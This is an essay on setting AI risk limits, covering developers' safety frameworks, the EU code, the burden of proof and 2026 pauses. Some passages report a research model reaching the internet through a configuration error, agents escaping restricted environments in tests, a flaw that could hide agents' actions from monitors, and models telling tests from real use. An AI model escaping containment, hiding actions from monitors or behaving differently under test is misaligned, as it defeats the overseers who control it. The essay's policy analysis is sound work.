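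Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident without waiting for accidents to happen. They break an accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a lost power supply, estimate how often each one happens, and combine the results. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works poorly for AI because it assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has thought of. Records of past incidents are also patchy and rarely show what the AI contributed.

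Combining the estimates is also harder. Most current models of AI risk assume that the steps leading to a disaster are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success. If they are independent, the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If whatever makes the first step succeed also guarantees the second, the chance is 1 in 100. The same two estimates can therefore give a risk that meets the British limit or one a hundred times above it.

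The strictest limit, 1 in 800 billion, has a further problem that better data would not solve. Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a 1 in a trillion chance of causing extinction. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does, the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000. That is within the looser limit of 1 in 10,000 but 8 million times higher than the strictest one. Researchers might one day be able to check whether a system meets the looser limit, but nobody could show that a complicated system meets the strictest one, because they would have to be almost impossibly sure of their own reasoning.

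### Capability thresholds in place of risk

Developers can't measure the risk well, so they mostly measure what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. The amount of computing power used in training is even easier to measure, and the EU uses it to pick out models that need closer attention. But Koessler and colleagues consider it too crude a measure for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

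They recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first choose the risk threshold, then work out how a model could lead to the harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Take the limit of an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and suppose that 50 groups a year try to carry one out:

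permitted increase per group = 1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 1 in 500,000

No experiment with volunteers could detect such a small change, so the company would have to rely heavily on judgement to turn it into a test score. The risk also depends on conditions outside the company, so the same model would exceed the limit if the number of groups doubled. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most developers do not track changes in such conditions.

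A capability threshold can also be too strict. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is. A model might cross the threshold because it can explain how to make a pathogen, even if nobody could obtain the materials.

Test results are uncertain, so Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. Suppose the threshold is a 15-point rise in the share of novices who can complete some step towards a weapon. A trial finds a rise of 10 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 18. Because the top of that range is above the threshold, they would treat the result as a reason to run a larger trial. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model after release. Models also increasingly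 distinguish tests from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which makes a good result less reassuring.

Capability thresholds are still useful because a developer can test for an ability before release, and outsiders can repeat the test. These thresholds most closely resemble a limit on hazard, such as a cap on how much explosive a factory may store.

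### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Developers often consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a world in which it doesn't exist. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, since a developer shouldn't be held responsible for, say, hackers who were already active. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses marginal risk to help decide which dangers a safety framework should cover.

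The result depends on what the model is compared with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Some developers compare themselves with competitors, and GovAI reports that certain frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. In its May 2025 policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's framework applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

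Ziosi and colleagues compare the danger to that facing a frog in slowly heating water. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before, no single step looks alarming, but after 25 releases the risk is nearly eleven times what it was. European transport regulators use a rule that looks similar, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so passengers don't face both risks, whereas a new AI model adds its risk to that of the models people already use.

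The open-weight framework would set the strictest checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. It has the same weakness, because as the best models improve, a release that would have needed an outside audit last year may need only a simple evaluation this year, even though it is just as dangerous.

A regulator could prevent the drift by fixing the baseline at a date before capable AI existed and limiting what all models together add to it. Koessler and colleagues also advise stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. With a fixed baseline, however, a developer could exceed the limit because of what its rivals had already released. This is uncomfortable for the developer, but a limit on total danger requires it.

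### How much risk do developers say they will accept?

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion ranged from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (the framework could hardly address it better). One or more researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

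The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13% for stating how much risk they would accept, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company gave a tolerance that combined severity with probability.

OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This defines the size of the harm but not the probability of it that the company would accept, which could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Google DeepMind said it attached no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models because those thresholds were exploratory.

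The scores should be interpreted with some care. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write one of the frameworks, and they judged only what companies had published, so a careful company with brief documents would score badly. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The benchmark was also demanding, which made low scores almost inevitable. None of this affects the finding about probability, which anyone can check by looking for a number in the documents.

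### What counts as acceptable under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a limit. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each major danger, a signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and explain why they are appropriate. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The signatory also has to leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to act, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

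Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the related commitment that safeguards must keep the risks "acceptable" throughout the model's life. These provisions make no exception for cost, so in form they set a fixed limit on residual risk, but each company chooses its own level. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them.

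Still, the code does more than a purely voluntary framework. A company has to give the EU's AI Office its reasons, and officials can compare them with those of other companies. A developer that accepted ten times as much risk as the rest would at least have to explain why.

### Is a threshold a limit or a trigger?

A limit requires a developer to stop, whereas a trigger lets it carry on once it has added safeguards. Most AI thresholds have been triggers from the start. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

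In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

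Under the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI would stop developing any model that still scored Critical after safeguards, and would deploy only models that scored Medium or below. This limited the risk that remained after safeguards, although OpenAI did the scoring. The April 2025 version measures a model's ability before safeguards. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough for that level. Deployment depends on whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

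So the release was not necessarily a breach. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra in August while it strengthened its controls, and the framework lets it continue once it considers them adequate. The episode shows that the framework's top level works as a trigger for stronger controls.

Judging a model by the risk that remains after safeguards is reasonable in principle. Nuclear regulators assess a reactor by the risk that remains once containment is in place, and a dangerous model behind excellent safeguards might pose less risk than a weaker model with none. But a nuclear regulator can compare the remaining risk with a published figure. OpenAI's framework gives no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm, so outsiders can't make that comparison. To turn Critical into a limit, OpenAI would have to state such a figure, or name a level of ability at which it would not release a model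 whatever the safeguards.

### Objections and the burden of proof

#### "Nobody can measure the risk"

This objection is correct about the numerical limits, but it only slightly weakens the case for Article 5 or for a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons. For dangers that do need a numerical limit, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether a model exceeds the limit, the developer can go ahead if a regulator has to prove that it does, but not if the developer has to prove that it doesn't.

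The Future of Life Institute favours the second rule for the most capable systems, and compares it with the evidence that companies selling cars, medicines or sandwiches have to provide. Raman and colleagues want much the same. British law already puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder under the reasonably practicable test, so the change would be smaller than it may sound.

A limit of 1 in 800 billion would amount to a ban, as developers might object, because nobody could prove they had met it. A developer might eventually be able to prove that a system with limited abilities and strong controls meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and a regulator could require this proof only above a capability threshold, so that ordinary software is exempt. Some safe and useful models would still be delayed for years because nobody could prove they were safe. That delay seems acceptable when the possible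 harm is irreversible and very large, but not for every harm on Raman and colleagues' list.

A developer that must prove its risk is below the limit has a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. Regulators could also commission their own estimates.

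#### "AI can be used for anything"

Developers sometimes compare a general-purpose model to electricity and say they can't answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept that a limit must specify which effects count. They would apply it mainly where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. The limit would cover a virus designed with a chatbot's help, but not the loss of a translator's job.

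#### "Any number would be arbitrary"

Keating could defend one in a million as roughly the right size for a limit, even if the exact figure was arbitrary. Nobody can defend a limit on extinction risk that way while the candidate limits differ by a factor of 80 million. Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the company's admission that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

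But a regulator can act without settling the whole dispute. Everyone who accepts any row of the table agrees that a yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 is too high. That figure could serve as an outer limit while the argument about a stricter one continues. It would be very loose, and regulators should not present a risk just below it as tolerable.

#### "Companies will just redefine it"

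According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues also found that other commitments had been weakened without a clear explanation.

A limit isn't fixed for a company that can rewrite it, so the obvious remedy is for someone else to set it. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% thought third parties should set such thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses one. Governments can also weaken limits, particularly when they want their own companies to beat competitors. But they usually have to do so in public, and a developer whose model exceeds a government's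 limit can't change that limit on its own the month after release.

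## If the safest practicable AI is still too dangerous

Suppose a developer has adopted every safeguard that a regulator could reasonably demand, and its next AI system would still carry a high chance of catastrophe. The argument for stopping resembles the one for closing the fuel plant, except that the system may not exist yet:

1. Some level of catastrophic risk is intolerable, whatever ordinary benefits come with it.
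2. Even with the best practicable safeguards, this system would be above that level.
3. The developer can choose not to build or release the system, and that would be safer.
4. So the developer should not build or release it yet.

The conclusion covers one system at one time, because safeguards may improve. Somebody could accept it without wanting to end AI research.

Leading developers accept the first premise, at least in principle. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, which implies that some levels are unacceptable. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the cost of human control, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third premises.

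### Is the risk above the limit?

Many AI researchers think the long-run risk is high. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one group, the median estimate of the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. The median was also 5% in a group that considered only the next 100 years, and 10% in a group that considered only disasters caused by humans failing to control advanced AI.

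Losing control is just one way for AI to cause extinction, so the 10% should have been no higher than the 5%. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests the answers are rough guesses that depend partly on the wording.

A 5% risk spread evenly over 100 years is about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times HSE's limit for a member of the public, which would be a very loose limit for extinction. But the 5% covers all AI. If developers released 20 frontier models a year and each contributed equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 40,000, which is below the limit. Future systems probably account for much more of the risk than present ones, though. The researchers were also estimating the risk with the safeguards they expect, not with the best practicable ones. The survey therefore supports a cap on the whole industry's risk better than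 it supports the second premise for any particular system.

Developers' risk reports do cover particular systems. Anthropic's policy requires a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards, and on whether the benefits justify it. The company must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. But the policy does not require the company to estimate a probability. In a 2025 pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe, Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible. Readers can't tell from this whether the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, because many people would also call 1 in 1,000 very low.

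Anthropic (2026) said in February that it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological weapons risk from a given model was low, because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to appear before such trials finish. Anthropic adopted extra safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty is about what the models could help someone do, so good safeguards might still keep the remaining risk low.

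Better tests would solve only part of the problem. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios, and that experts disagree about how a catastrophe could unfold and how likely each step is.

Anthropic's policy sets out what it thinks any developer should be able to show at four levels of ability, and what it expects to manage itself:

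| What the AI can do | What a developer should be able to show | What Anthropic says about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | It expects to keep meeting this standard, but can't guarantee it |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | The same for well-resourced groups | It will extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses |
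| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not do this | It expects to keep meeting this standard, but can't guarantee it |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Users, malicious staff and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe | It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but can't guarantee how safe such AI would be |

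In the last row, Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard it recommends. That is a good reason to want the evidence before anyone builds such a system, although Anthropic is not saying that the risk will be intolerable.

There is evidence, too, that present risk is low. Today's systems may be unable to cause a catastrophe even if they tried, and under Anthropic's policy, the argument that a system won't commit serious sabotage can at first rest mainly on what it can't do. Companies can also watch their systems closely. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some succeeded, but OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security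 concerns*).

However, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

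Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says the danger depends heavily on how people build and govern it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little real argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is surely right that developers' choices affect the risk, but the second premise already allows for this because it is about the risk that remains after the developer has made the best choices it practicably can.

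This evidence does not show that any system now on sale carries a yearly risk of extinction above 1 in 10,000, or that the systems developers hope to build next will be below that figure. The answer therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, the second premise can be replaced with a weaker one, that the developer cannot show its system would be below the limit with the best practicable safeguards. This is much easier to establish and still supports waiting for better evidence.

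### "Rivals will build it anyway"

Developers often respond to the third premise by arguing that if one of them stopped, its rivals would build the system anyway and nobody would be safer. Anthropic changed its safety policy largely for this reason.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that promise.

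Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Another reason Anthropic gave was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. It also said that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody could yet secure a model against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers.

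Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for openly giving up the limit instead of quietly raising it. Still, the new policy is mostly based on what is feasible. The company now sets public goals that are meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and it does not treat them as hard commitments. This is weaker than the British duty because no regulator or court decides whether Anthropic could reasonably have done more.

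Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has not promised to stop if a careless rival is close behind. A revision in April added that it may pause in other cases, and the current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

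If Anthropic relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead when the overall danger is high, it must also write a report comparing its safeguards with theirs, describing the benefits of continuing, and explaining what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve the report.

The change angered many people who follow AI safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many of them think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. They ask why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic won't. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so nobody should have treated it as permanent. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped this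 one before keeping it had required much sacrifice. Rivals that might have been willing to pause alongside Anthropic now have less reason to expect it to pause.

#### Does stopping alone achieve anything?

The rival-developer reply works well for misuse, since a terrorist could turn to another company's model. It is weaker if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, because each system then brings its own chance of disaster. A developer that doesn't build one lowers the total risk, unless its rivals respond by building more systems or taking less care.

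To justify continuing, the developer therefore has to claim that its presence makes the others safer. Suppose its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and four less careful rivals each have a system with a 5 in 1,000 chance. The total risk is about 21 in 1,000. If the careful developer stops and the rivals behave the same, the total falls to 20 in 1,000. So continuing is safer than stopping only if the developer's research, example and lobbying reduce the rivals' risk by more than 5%. If its own system is as dangerous as theirs, it has to reduce their risk by more than 25%.

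Anthropic has some evidence of such influence. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies copied its approach to blocking help with biological weapons. But it gained at least part of that influence while it was promising to pause. A successful developer can also make its rivals more reckless, because they hurry to catch up.

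Every developer also has a reason to see itself as the careful one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested no single company could slow down without regulation. Each company is one of the rivals the other would worry about if it slowed down.

### An old waste store or a new plant?

ONR lets work on an old nuclear waste store exceed a risk limit because the work gets rid of the waste. An AI developer may think its own case is similar, since its rivals' systems would still be there if it stopped work. But to get the same exception, it should have to show that its new system would reduce the danger from existing ones.

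Using a dangerous model could sometimes reduce an existing danger. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's computers, and a corrected version is now publicly available. More capable AI might find many such flaws before criminals do. That would be a reason to let a developer use a dangerous model under tight control to repair software, but not to let it sell the model to everyone. Similarly, an owner who is allowed to empty an old waste store is not thereby allowed to make more waste.

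Models that people can already download are a legacy hazard, because nobody can recall every copy. A model that nobody has trained yet is more like a new plant. Refusing permission for it leaves the old danger in place but prevents a new one, and developers usually intend each new model to be more capable than the last.

The rival-developer reply fails when a regulator has authority over every developer, because the regulator can refuse permission to the rivals too. The reply can at most justify a company in continuing while nobody stops its rivals, so it can't justify that company in opposing a rule that would stop them all. A developer that says it would stop if everyone else did has, in effect, given a reason to support such a rule.

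Anthropic accepts much of this. It says in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. Law also avoids a problem with private agreements, which is that competitors who agreed to slow down together might be breaking competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

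No existing regulator covers every developer in the world, so a national regulator faces a version of the same problem, but it can achieve much more than one company can. If it had authority over four of five equally dangerous developers, it could remove four-fifths of the risk of losing control by holding them back, as long as the fifth did not speed up. It could also offer to hold its own developers back in return for similar restraint abroad. A company can't credibly make that offer if its competitors at home are free to carry on.

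### What people would lose by waiting

Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI can cure diseases this soon, a year's delay would mean that some people die before they can be cured. Their claims are as serious as those of the people whom a risk limit protects, so it would be wrong to treat earlier cures like extra profit.

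How far this reply succeeds depends mainly on how large the risk is. Suppose a new AI system would save 10 million lives a year, and delaying it for a year would give researchers time to make it safer. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it costs if:

reduction in the chance of extinction > 10 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 800

If the system had a 5% chance of causing extinction, the year of work would have to remove only a fortieth of that risk to make up for the lives lost. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, even removing all of it would not be enough.

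So for a system near the loosest limit, someone who counts only expected deaths among people alive today could reasonably oppose a long delay. They would need good evidence for the 10 million figure, though, and a promise to cure most diseases is weaker evidence than a treatment that has passed a trial. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. Many of the people at risk might also never receive the new medicines, and under the fairness argument, saving more lives in total is not enough to settle their claim.

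A delay is also harder to justify if nobody uses it well. If developers spent the year making their systems more capable in secret, patients would have waited for nothing. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he warned that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

Delaying the most dangerous system would also leave some of AI's benefits available. Scientists can keep using existing models, and a developer might build a system that predicts how drugs behave but can't run a company's computers or direct its own research. People who object that delay sacrifices benefits should count only what would be lost by using the safest alternative, which could be much less than the full value of advanced AI.

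### Between building and banning

A developer could restrict who uses a system, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* describes OpenAI's plan to give vetted security specialists gradually wider access through a programme called Daybreak. They could use the model to confirm software flaws, analyse malicious programs and develop ways to detect attacks. A developer can also limit what the system does for everyone else, as OpenAI did with the public version of Astra.

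These measures suit dangers that come from customers, but they help much less when a system is dangerous during training or inside the company. OpenAI's problem in September arose with a research model, and no restriction on customers would have prevented it. For that kind of danger, the developer has to limit its own use of the system or stop training it.

#### OpenAI's training pause and shelved model

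OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. In its tests, agents that tried to escape found previously unknown software flaws and wrongly configured services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

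This was a real, conditional pause, and OpenAI tested its defences during it. But OpenAI set the condition itself, judged whether it had met it, and announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks afterwards. "Confident" is also a vague standard for a company that loses money while it waits. The condition would have been much more credible if an outside evaluator had had the power to keep training paused.

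OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. This is evidence that a large developer will sometimes withhold a finished product that fails a safety test, even when rivals are close behind.

After the cancellation, OpenAI continued the series and had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. A short gap is compatible with the stop argument, which is only a case for "not yet". The cancellation worked as a limit only if the new models had to pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If OpenAI had lowered the standard for them, the cancellation would only have delayed a release.

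#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model develops its basic abilities. The company had planned to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says the delay happened because Anthropic had decided the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, not because of a safety incident. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress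 by January, it will wait longer.

Delaying pre-training is better than pausing after it, for the same reason that ONR applies its limits most strictly to new plants. There is no finished model to steal, and the company has not yet spent money that it would be tempted to justify by carrying on. But Anthropic has given no figure or outside test for judging whether its progress is good enough, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a restart in January is justified or simply happened on schedule.

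Both companies stopped work without waiting for their rivals, which weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its pause, though a broker also began recommending them that day and the company joined a major share index. But these pauses lasted, or will last, for weeks, and a developer might behave very differently if making its system safe would take three years.

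### Could pacing rules take the place of voluntary pauses?

Amodei wants AI development to slow down. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he considers stopping or pausing it both hard to achieve and undesirable. But the laws he proposes would let the authorities stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society. The authorities could also block a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

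These powers would let a regulator act on the stop argument even if the developer had taken every practicable precaution, and do so before training, when stopping is easiest. But Amodei does not propose a maximum probability of disaster, and would let the regulator set the capability levels. If the regulator defined an "unacceptable" risk as one that a competent developer could have avoided, the new law would amount to another reasonably practicable duty.

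Amodei also proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. He compares his speed limits to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The limits are meant to prevent AI systems from designing ever more capable successors without human involvement, faster than people can check them. Even if training took no time, the waiting period would limit this process to between four and six generations a year.

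The waiting period would be a fixed limit on speed, which an inspector could check far more easily than a probability of extinction, but it would not limit how dangerous a model could eventually become. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use the model to develop more capable ones, though it may use it for security and safety research. Two weeks seems very short for finding out whether a model is hiding something, especially since Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that newer models exist by the time they finish.

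OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Amodei by proposing a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise in steps. Before moving up a step, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the dangers at that level, starting by showing that people could see and understand what the model was doing. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the argument for stopping requires. But OpenAI did not say what government should do or what would happen to a company that ignored the cap.

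OpenAI would measure progress partly by "perplexity", which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Perplexity also measures general ability rather than danger. Two models could score the same while one had far better safeguards, so a limit on perplexity would need separate safety standards.

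Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. Others suspect the motives of the companies asking for rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get regulations that would hold back its competitors. These motives are relevant, but they don't settle whether a rule is good. A rule is much harder to dismiss as protection for Anthropic or OpenAI if it would have stopped their own models when they failed a safety test than if it mainly burdens newcomers.

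Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, and would let the regulator decide where to set that threshold. If the regulator set it relative to the best current models, the threshold would rise as those models improved. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, though it might eventually bring many more developers under the rules.
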